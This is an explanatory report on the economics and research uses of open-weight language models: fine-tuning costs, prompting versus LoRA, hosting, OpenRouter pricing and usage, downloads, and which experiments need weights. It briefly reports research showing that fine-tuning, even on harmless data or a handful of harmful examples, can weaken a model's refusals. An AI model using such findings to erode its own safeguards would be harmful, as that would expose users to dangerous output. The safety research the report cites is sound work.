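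QLoRA, which a University of Washington team published in 2023, also compresses the frozen weights. It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 and converts the weights back to higher precision in small blocks when they are needed for a calculation. The adapter stays at full precision because training changes it in steps too small for 4 bits to record. The frozen weights of the 8-billion-parameter model then take up 4 gigabytes, which a gaming computer can handle. For a model with 65 billion parameters, the team reported that the memory needed for fine-tuning fell from more than 780 gigabytes, which requires a rack of hardware, to less than 48, which fits on one professional graphics card.

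### What low-cost projects achieved

Stanford's Alpaca made cheap fine-tuning famous in March 2023. The team started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model and spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, the H100's predecessor, and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

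That result overstated Alpaca's ability. Later in 2023, Berkeley researchers trained similar models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the answers, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks the training data did not cover. The models had mostly learned the style of the stronger model they imitated. A small panel's preferences between fluent answers are therefore poor evidence that two models are equally knowledgeable.

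In the s1 project, published in early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,000 questions, with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and then to 17 when the team made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed reasoning model released a few months earlier, scored the equivalent of about 13. On graduate-level science questions, however, s1 scored well below o1-preview.

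A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics. The s1 team suggests that Qwen's pretraining data already contained plenty of reasoning, and that fine-tuning taught the model to use what it had learned from that data. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and did not give clearly better results, which fits that explanation. If it is right, cheap fine-tuning depends heavily on how good the base model is.

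Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026) describe a probably more typical case in *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*. They adapted two small open models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, to write code with particular software libraries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 21,600 exercises with solutions for each of three fields, removed those with invalid code, and trained the models on the rest with LoRA. They paid $374 in total for GPT-4o. By the rule above, one pass of the larger model through one field's exercises, about 11 million tokens, should take an H100 around four minutes and cost about 20 cents. Even if the chip ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the data would cost far more than the training.

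Companies have also begun to build products on Moonshot's Kimi models. The investor Tunguz quotes Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, on an experiment with Kimi K2.6. Fine-tuning on sample answers raised the model's pass rate from 11% to 15% on 100 tasks from Harvey's own benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus passed 14% of the same tasks. Running the tasks cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus.

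The cost gap is much better evidence than the scores. The scores of 15 and 14 passes differ by only one task. Even the rise from 11 to 15 could be luck. If fine-tuning had no effect and exactly four tasks changed from one run to the next, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Most of the saving has little to do with fine-tuning, since an unmodified Kimi K2.6 is the same size and should cost about the same to run. So far, Harvey has shown that a cheap open model can roughly match an expensive closed one on a test where both fail most tasks.

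Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, went further and put a modified Kimi K2.5 into its product under the name Composer. Tunguz quotes the company's claim that Composer 2.5 is up to ten times more efficient than models of similar ability. That figure is a best case and comes from the seller. Still, Cursor could have kept buying from closed developers, and its decision to build on open weights is some evidence that doing so makes financial sense, at least for a company with its own AI engineers.

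### What the quoted costs leave out

None of these figures is the full cost of a custom model. The table includes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, although it is a general model rather than a custom one, because DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of its costs.

| Project | Quoted cost | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Under $600 | Data from OpenAI and the final training run | Base model, staff, failed runs, evaluation |
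| s1 | About $21 at current rents | The final training run | Base model, data, staff, failed runs, evaluation |
| DeepSeek R1 | $294,000 | Reinforcement learning, further fine-tuning and some data preparation | Base model, staff, earlier experiments, evaluation |
| Freire and colleagues | $374 | Data from GPT-4o | Base models, all training runs, staff, evaluation |
| Harvey | $84 | Running 100 tasks | Everything spent on making the model |

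Leaving out the base model is reasonable when estimating what the next user will pay, because that user also gets the weights free, but it is misleading when estimating what it costs society to produce such a model. Meta used about 82,000 A100 hours to pretrain the Llama model that Alpaca's team then fine-tuned in 24 A100 hours. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million, nearly twenty times the figure for R1, and said that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The low costs reported for Alpaca and s1 therefore don't prove that frontier AI has become cheap, because they cover only a small final part of the work.

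The next user does have to deal with the other omissions. Sinha, Bastos and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoAdapt* why the work takes so long. A team has to choose a base model, prepare data, decide between prompting and several kinds of training, and then find good settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Small changes in any of these can spoil the result, so even experienced teams often need weeks or months of trial and error. Sinha and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of AI agents that does much of this automatically. Across ten tasks, its accuracy was on average 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier automated tools. They did not compare it with a good engineer, so it is still unclear how much labour it would save on a real project.

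Data can cost even more than engineering. If a law firm's staff spend 15 minutes writing each of 1,000 training examples, the work takes 250 hours and costs $25,000 at $100 an hour, while the training run costs a few dollars. The Alpaca, s1 and Freire teams avoided this expense by having a stronger closed model write the answers. This is distillation, the practice disputed in the July letters, and the terms of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. The cheapest custom models have therefore relied on closed models as well as open ones.

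Evaluation is the easiest cost to skip. An organisation has to check that the custom model does its job better than the original and has not become worse at other tasks. It should also repeat any safety tests, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A medical model also needs clinical testing.

### When fine-tuning is the wrong choice

Prompting is often cheaper because it involves no training. The user puts instructions and a few solved examples into each request. Retrieval automates this by searching a library for the examples or documents most relevant to each request and inserting them. Freire's team compared both methods with LoRA. They gave the models three examples per request, chosen in advance or by retrieval, and measured the percentage of programming problems each solved on the first attempt.

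| Model and test | Unmodified | Fixed examples | Retrieval | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, general Python | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder, general Python | 30.5 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| StarCoder, Scikit-learn | 13.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder, Scikit-learn | 32.9 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 33.9 |
| StarCoder, OpenCV | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| DeepSeekCoder, OpenCV | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

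LoRA had the highest score in five of the six rows, and Freire and colleagues conclude that it is the most reliable of the three methods, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The test on OpenCV, an image-processing library, has only ten problems, so the rise from 20% to 50% means three more problems solved. On Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, LoRA raised DeepSeekCoder's score by only one point. On general Python, prompting, which requires no training, did as well as LoRA for DeepSeekCoder.

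The biggest difference in the table comes from the choice of base model. DeepSeekCoder solved 32.9% of the Scikit-learn problems without any modification, while StarCoder solved only 20.4% after LoRA training. An organisation using StarCoder would have gained more by switching to DeepSeekCoder than by training StarCoder. Both models are very small by current standards. Larger models generally make better use of examples in a prompt, so prompting would probably do better with a model that an organisation would choose today.

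The experiment also shows that judging a custom model by how its code looks can be misleading. Retrieval raised StarCoder's Scikit-learn code by 11.7 points on a measure of similarity to the reference solutions, but the share of problems it solved fell by 8.6 points.

Long prompts add a cost to every request, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no examples in the prompt, but this cost is modest for a small model. Three of these exercises add about 1,600 tokens to a request. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so a million such requests to an 8-billion-parameter model would use about 18 extra GPU-hours, or $53. That is more than the $2 training run but much less than the cost of a week of an engineer's time. Retrieval also has an advantage when facts change, because replacing a document in the library is easier than retraining the model.

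Fine-tuning may also be too late to introduce specialist text. Researchers tested this in 2026 with three collections of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry text, mathematical proofs and music in a text notation. Following the usual method, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned it on one of the collections. For comparison, they pretrained other copies on the same total number of tokens, with the specialist text repeated many times and making up as much as 5% of the mixture, and then fine-tuned those in the same way.

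Early mixing lowered the models' prediction error on unseen specialist text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Matching these small gains without early mixing took much more training, 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens in the case of music. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. In chemistry, which ordinary web text covers better, early mixing closed only 23% of the gap between the two model sizes.

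The likely reason is overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. During fine-tuning, the models trained only on specialist text, and their error on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the general text mixed in seems to have prevented this, so the models could train on the same specialist text more than thirty times and still benefit. The models with early mixing also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, since they had less left to learn. But the method needs a fair amount of specialist text. With 30 million tokens or fewer, a long pretraining run repeated the text so often that the advantage shrank or disappeared, and adding the text near the end of pretraining could work better.

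Whether this saves money depends on how much the organisation will use the model. By the rule above, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens costs about $2,500 at $3 an hour. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model for five passes through 300 million tokens costs about $56. The smaller model is cheaper to run, and the researchers estimate that these savings offset the higher training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. An organisation that processed a billion tokens a day would need nearly three years to reach that total.

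The comparison also favours early mixing because both models had only 200 billion tokens of pretraining. In practice, the free alternative is a model like Llama 3.1, which had 75 times as much. The experiment did not test whether a specialist model pretrained from scratch could make up for that difference. Early mixing makes most sense for an organisation that has a lot of unusual text and expects very heavy use. The organisation also needs a general pretraining corpus, which the researchers had because they used OLMo, a fully open model family.

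### Running the finished model

To answer a request at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts this to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
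|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One H100 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | Four H100s |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least 18 H100s |

The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3. The 1.4 terabytes covers only the weights, and the computer needs more memory for the text it is working on. The weights may also take slightly more space than this, because developers often keep some of them at greater precision. For example, the smallest download of Amazon's Ergo is 626 gigabytes, although its 1.1 trillion parameters would take 550 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits each.

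Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of the 896, according to Moonshot AI. This greatly reduces the computing per token, so the model runs much faster than its size suggests. It does not reduce memory needs in the same way, because the next token may need a different 16 experts, and fetching them from slower storage each time would make the model very slow.

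For comparison, Nvidia says that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fits comfortably on one server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Such a server has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so Kimi K3 would need two. EconoTimes gave a price of $6.88 an hour for an H200 in late November, so renting 16 would cost about $110 an hour, or about $80,000 a month. Three servers with eight H100s each would also hold the model, for about $52,000 a month, but spreading a model over more machines tends to slow it down.

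A busy company can spread that bill over millions of requests. A clinic that sends a few hundred a day pays the same rent for machines that mostly sit idle, so it can't afford to run a free 2.8-trillion-parameter model itself. It can instead pay a hosting company by the token, at market prices that have fallen steeply for many models. LoRA helps here too, because a host can keep one copy of a large model in memory and load each customer's small adapter when a request arrives. But the customer's text then goes to the host's computers. A hospital that wants open weights to keep patient notes in the building will probably have to choose a model small enough to run there.

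## Price and usage data on open models

Most organisations that use a large open model pay a hosting company by the token, much as they would pay OpenAI or Anthropic for a closed one. The prices they pay and the models they choose are therefore evidence of whether open weights widen access. In 2025 open models were far cheaper than closed ones, yet most buyers chose closed models. By November 2026 open models were processing most of the tokens on one large marketplace, but closed models still accounted for most of the spending.

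### The OpenRouter study

The main study is *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the inference market. They recorded each model's price and daily usage from May to September 2025 and matched these with benchmark scores.

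Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, although they cost about six times as much per token as open models, and took about 96% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition. Anyone with the hardware can host an open model, and 16 companies on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

The gap in ability was much smaller. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models people used averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score. They averaged 93% on a broad test of knowledge and 83% on programming problems. Open models were also catching up faster. In the first half of 2024 they took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on GPQA, and a year later they took 13 weeks.

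Nagle and Yue then estimated how much money buyers could have saved:

1. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and charged $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00.
2. Where such a model existed, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and recalculated the bill. Spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57% and 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement. The median was 70.6%.
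3. They multiplied this by the size of the whole market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had put it at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Assuming exponential growth, Nagle and Yue arrived at $35.1 billion for the year, and 70.6% of that is $24.8 billion.

### Weak points in the savings estimate

The market may have been much smaller than $35.1 billion. Menlo's September 2026 survey put total enterprise spending on AI in 2025 at $33 billion, half of it going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. If those three companies' $16.5 billion was most of the market, the same method gives savings of about $12 billion. The two figures may not cover the same buyers, but they differ enough that $24.8 billion looks like a high estimate.

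OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, describes them as developers who want to be able to switch models and who are the most price-sensitive part of the market. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because other buyers are probably even less willing to try open models. That is plausible for usage, but a company that already gets a discount from Anthropic would save less by switching to an open model.

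A higher benchmark score does not guarantee a more useful model, because benchmark scores barely reflect how often a model invents facts or fails to finish a long task. The usage data also exclude fine-tuned models and models people run on their own machines, so open models' actual share of use in 2025 was probably above 20%. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could have made some of the savings by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

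Frank Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation. The paper discloses this affiliation and acknowledges its own limits. In a post for the Foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) goes further, calling open models "economically indispensable". The paper also gives a lesser-known, more modest estimate of their value at the time, which is that their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed models if open ones had disappeared in 2025.

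### Price per token and price per task

The savings estimate assumes that an open model uses as many tokens as the closed model it replaces, but in 2025 open models often used more. Customers pay for a reasoning model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Nous Research found in *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* that open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The ratio was about three on trivial questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and less than two on mathematics and logic puzzles.

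The test was small, with five trivial questions, six mathematics problems and a few puzzles, each run five times. The results also included striking exceptions. On a problem about apple trees, DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both are open-weight models, so the difference comes from how their developers trained them.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that models of similar accuracy could differ fivefold in the tokens they used. It also found a gap between closed models, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using 5,198 tokens and GPT-5 using 2,336.

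The cost of a task is its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. Suppose a closed model charges $1.80 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and an open model charges a sixth of that, $0.30 and $2. The table compares three kinds of work. The first assumes that the open model writes ten times as much as the closed one, the worst ratio Nous Research found, and the others assume that it writes twice as much.

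| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens, closed | Output tokens, open | 1,000 tasks, closed | 1,000 tasks, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial question | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | $2.58 | $4.03 |
| Mathematics problem | 200 | 3,000 | 6,000 | $36 | $12 |
| One step of an agent's work | 85,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 | $167 | $30 |

The open model is six times cheaper per token in every row, but it costs 56% more for the trivial question and a third as much for the mathematics problem. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, rereading its instructions, files and earlier results at each step. Nearly all of its tokens are input, so wordy output adds little to the cost, and the open model keeps most of its price advantage unless it needs many more steps.

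Failures also add to the cost. If the closed model completes 80% of the agent steps correctly and the open one 40%, 1,000 successes cost $209 with the closed model and $76 with the open one, excluding the cost of time spent finding and repairing mistakes.

Even if every replacement model had used twice as many tokens as the model it replaced, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by at least 41% on Nagle and Yue's median estimate and about 15% on their lowest.

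Nagle and Yue's use of the lowest listed price may be a bigger problem. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models at competing hosts. They found that the same model's quality could vary sharply between hosts, and that price did not reliably predict it. One host's copy performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Nagle and Yue report that their results hold with the median price, but a buyer still has to test the host as well as the model.

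Companies' actual AI bills avoid several of these problems. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Lindy, a 25-person start-up whose AI bill had exceeded its payroll. In June 2026 Lindy replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model. The company says its inference costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower replies. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese open models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and firms whose switch went badly have less reason to announce it.

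### Usage in 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on its marketplace, which Nagle and Yue studied, rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Other sources also show growth, but among different groups of customers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) give figures for a rival service. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) covers customers of the data company Databricks. Menlo surveyed 400 decision-makers at American companies.

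| Customers | Date | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | No figure |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 31% | No figure |
| American companies (Menlo) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The Menlo survey probably reflects ordinary corporate use most closely, though 财联社 points out in *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) that Menlo invests in Anthropic. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.

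Open models' share of tokens can be very different from their share of customers. In June, when open models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens, about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Agents widen the gap because they use more tokens per request. On OpenRouter in November, they accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests, so a few companies with busy agents can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

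The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November, from $0.88 to $0.14. Much of the fall came from changes in what customers bought. OpenRouter attributes 33% of it to reusing stored input, which costs much less than processing it afresh, and 28% to customers moving to cheaper open models, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models by The Stochastic Parrot, found that the list prices of closed models were a median of 5.6 times as high as those of open models, with no clear change in the gap since 2023.

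### Why buyers stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why open models aren't used more, but cannot tell which matter most. One sound reason is that a team that has spent months fitting its prompts and software to one model has to redo much of that work to switch to another. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the savings estimate leaves out this cost. Another is that a large vendor offers contracts and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Other reasons are mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model makes a company's data public, or that a Chinese model running on an American server sends its prompts to China.

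Habit seems to keep teams with the same vendor. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, which BigDATAwire summarised, only 11% of teams had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing vendor.

The 2026 surge in usage suggests that many buyers had also judged open models correctly. OpenRouter says that early in the year only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that usage of open models grew rapidly once open models could do this. If so, the 2025 benchmarks did not measure an ability that customers cared about, and some of what Nagle and Yue called underuse was a sensible refusal to buy a worse product. Growing bills must also have encouraged switching, since a company has little reason to spend a month changing models to save $200.

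### Downloads and derivative models

Marketplace data doesn't cover models that people run themselves, so researchers mostly rely on download counts from Hugging Face for these. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in summer 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

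Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. An automated software test that fetches a small model every hour adds thousands of downloads a year, even if no one reads the model's output. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. The count also excludes copies downloaded from other websites and doesn't show how people use the model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked, partly because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing.

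Download counts can differ hugely from actual use. Llama still ranked second in total downloads in March 2026, but its share of tokens among leading open models on OpenRouter had fallen from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27% of those tokens within about two months of release, though it accounted for a very small share of downloads.

Derivative models are better evidence of what people build on. These are fine-tuned versions and adapters that users upload to Hugging Face, labelled with the model they started from. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But companies seldom upload the custom models they sell, and an abandoned hobby project with more than five downloads counts as much as a popular product.

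Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cleaned the data more thoroughly. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old, which old software often fetches automatically. They also included image, speech and video models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Volunteers and international online groups accounted for more than half, partly because many people download a compressed or repackaged copy from a third party. A compressed Qwen model may count as an unaffiliated user's work, so these figures understate how much people rely on the original developers.

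Longpre and colleagues found that the market became much less concentrated after 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads, but that concentration began to rise again in 2025. Models that met a stricter standard of openness, with available training data, lost share throughout the period, falling from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Whether dependence has spread or moved

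In 2026, users of open models appear to rely heavily on a few Chinese companies. Seven of the ten most used developers of open models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-model tokens. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. Much of that money may go to the companies that host the models, since an American firm can run Kimi without paying Moonshot for each token.

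Buyers clearly have more hosts to choose from. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and customers such as Lindy have shown that they can leave an expensive supplier. Fewer people have used the freedom to alter a model. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers do any further training, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those rely on an outside partner. For most buyers, the main benefits of open weights so far are lower prices and more sellers.

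Access has therefore spread, but users have come to depend less on a few closed American developers and more on a few open Chinese ones. The new dependence is weaker in one respect, because Alibaba or Moonshot cannot withdraw a model that others already host. The leading model family has also changed often. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 and Llama had 44% in August 2024, before Qwen took the lead. But buyers dropped Llama quickly, which suggests they place little value on a model once better ones appear, so they still depend on the Chinese developers to keep publishing.

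## What open models have changed for researchers

Most buyers choose open models because they are cheap. Researchers also choose them because many experiments are impossible on a model that stays on its developer's computers. Supporters often say that open weights have democratised AI research, which could mean that more people use AI models, that more people study and build them, or that more people decide how the models are developed. The evidence that more people study and build models is much better than the evidence for the other two claims.

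### Use, research and control

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) discuss all three meanings of democratisation and a fourth, sharing the profits. They warn against equating democratisation with wider access, since the goals can conflict. For example, voters might want a dangerous model to stay closed.

Open weights account for little of the growth in AI use, because most people who use AI use closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, often without paying. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. Over half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

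Open weights have done even less to give the public a say in how AI develops. People who download a model can decide how their own copy behaves, but not what the developer builds next. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratising AI requires democratic governance, and they name Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps. In Anthropic's project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for one of the company's models. Meta was publishing its weights at the time and Anthropic was not, so a company can consult the public whether or not it releases its weights.

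### Research that needs more than an API

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorted published experiments by the access they required. It found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights of an open model, and 137 that used a closed one. In nearly all of the closed-model papers, researchers only sent prompts and studied the replies. Researchers with weights also fine-tuned models by their own methods, examined the models' internals, compressed and merged them, and measured how well they ran on different chips.

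In one paper, researchers examined how GPT-2 chooses its next word. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer adjusts. The researchers translated these adjustments into words and found that many of them made a recognisable group of related words more likely. By strengthening a few that favoured inoffensive language, they cut the model's toxic output by almost half. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-4, because the API returns only the reply and at most a few probabilities.

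*Modelpedia* (2026) suggests that this pattern is general. It catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which a language model extracted from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Most of the findings that came from changing something inside a model involved open models. But such findings were a minority even for open models, and most papers only compared measurements. Access to weights makes deeper experiments possible, but many researchers who have it don't run them.

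Researchers also need a model's weights to test new training methods, because a fine-tuning API runs the developer's own method. For example, researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton devised a simpler way to train a model on preferences between answers and tried it on two open models. Testing unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, requires weights too, because testers have to check whether further training brings the knowledge back.

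Researchers need more than a model's weights to test what happens if it never learns something in the first place. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes work by the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford that removed text about biological hazards from the data before pretraining. The resulting models resisted harmful fine-tuning about ten times better than models treated with earlier methods after pretraining. The team needed a pretraining dataset, the code to train on it and enough computing power to start from random weights.

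Researchers also need training data to find out where a model's behaviour came from. Several teams found that reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised some open-weight models' scores about as much as rewarding correct answers did. One likely explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions during training, but outsiders could not check because the developers had kept the data private. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from a model whose training text they had published and removing overlaps between that text and the new exercises. If the model then improves, memorised answers are a much less likely cause. Readers can also trace the model's written reasoning back to passages in its training data.

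Open models also make it easier to repeat someone else's experiment. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used Google's open model Gemma 4 to list the AI models used in each of 74,029 papers on language processing. They recorded the exact versions of the weights and software, so anyone can rerun the job as long as copies exist. It took about 90 GPU-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars.

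Researchers can no longer rerun many experiments that used closed models. Of the 20,575 papers in the study that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third relied on at least one version that the company had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. Authors also gave an exact version in only 14% of their mentions of these models, so a reader often can't tell which one to run. The findings may still be correct, and authors can reduce the damage by publishing the model's raw replies.

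| Research task | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Asking questions and scoring the replies | API |
| Fine-tuning on a modest dataset by the developer's method | API, if the developer sells this service |
| Reading or changing a model's internals | Weights |
| Testing a new fine-tuning or unlearning method | Weights |
| Rerunning an old experiment on the same model | A saved copy of the weights, with the settings |
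| Tracing a behaviour to the training text | Weights and data |
| Testing a change to pretraining, or repeating it | Data and training code |

Closed developers could offer researchers more, which could move the boundary between the first two rows and the rest. Researchers have obtained important results even through limited services. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, one team showed that a handful of harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5's refusals, and another used 3,600 examples to show that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. But a company can withdraw such a service or change its terms. While Miller and colleagues were conducting their study, OpenAI cut its upload limit for fine-tuning data from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

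### How much published research uses open models

Open models are now the usual choice in language research. Dong and colleagues found that 54% of the papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight language model and 48% used a closed one, with many using both. At the field's three main conferences, the share of papers using an open model rose from 23% in 2023 to 88% in 2026, while the share using a closed one rose from 33% to 65%. Researchers have therefore mostly added open models to their work rather than replacing closed ones.

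These counts are probably accurate. Dong and colleagues checked 425 of the extracted models by hand and found about 95% correct. But a paper counts the same whether it studies an open model's internals or only includes the model in a comparison table, so the counts measure how often papers use open models, not how often they need them.

Miller and colleagues looked at research that needed access to model weights. They started with highly cited papers that named certain models in the title or abstract, then discarded those that only prompted an open model. They report that 67% of the remaining papers fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. These percentages cover only papers that needed weights, so they don't show how much of all AI research needs them.

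Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the best count of model use across science in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*. They examined 522,248 papers that cited large pretrained models and used the wording around each citation to judge whether the researchers had used the model. Most papers only mentioned it, so counting citations would have greatly overstated use. By 2024, about 1.5% of scientific papers used or adapted such a model. Of the models that scientists adopted since 2019, 78% were open, and scientists adapted open models to their own data about twice as often as closed ones.

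Most of this use was of models that analyse images, often small ones several years old. Language models made up only a quarter, so the 78% figure doesn't show that science depends on open language models. Use of closed models was also growing far faster, by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023 compared with 24% for open ones, though from a much lower starting point.

University researchers wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample, and company researchers 50%. University researchers publish more than company researchers, so this doesn't show that they depend more on open weights. American institutions appeared on 65% of the papers, Chinese ones on 38%, and British and Canadian ones on 6% each. Dong and colleagues' larger and more recent count puts China first. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, and their figures imply that Chinese institutions earned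 credit for about 5,700 papers using open models since 2023, and American ones for about 4,200.

None of these studies shows how much research would not have been done without open weights. A researcher who fine-tuned Llama might otherwise have used a closed service, trained a small model or given up, and counting papers doesn't show which. The studies also don't cover unpublished work inside companies and governments, or measure how often researchers use the training data from fully open projects. Asking research teams which projects they had to abandon for lack of access would be one way to fill the gap.

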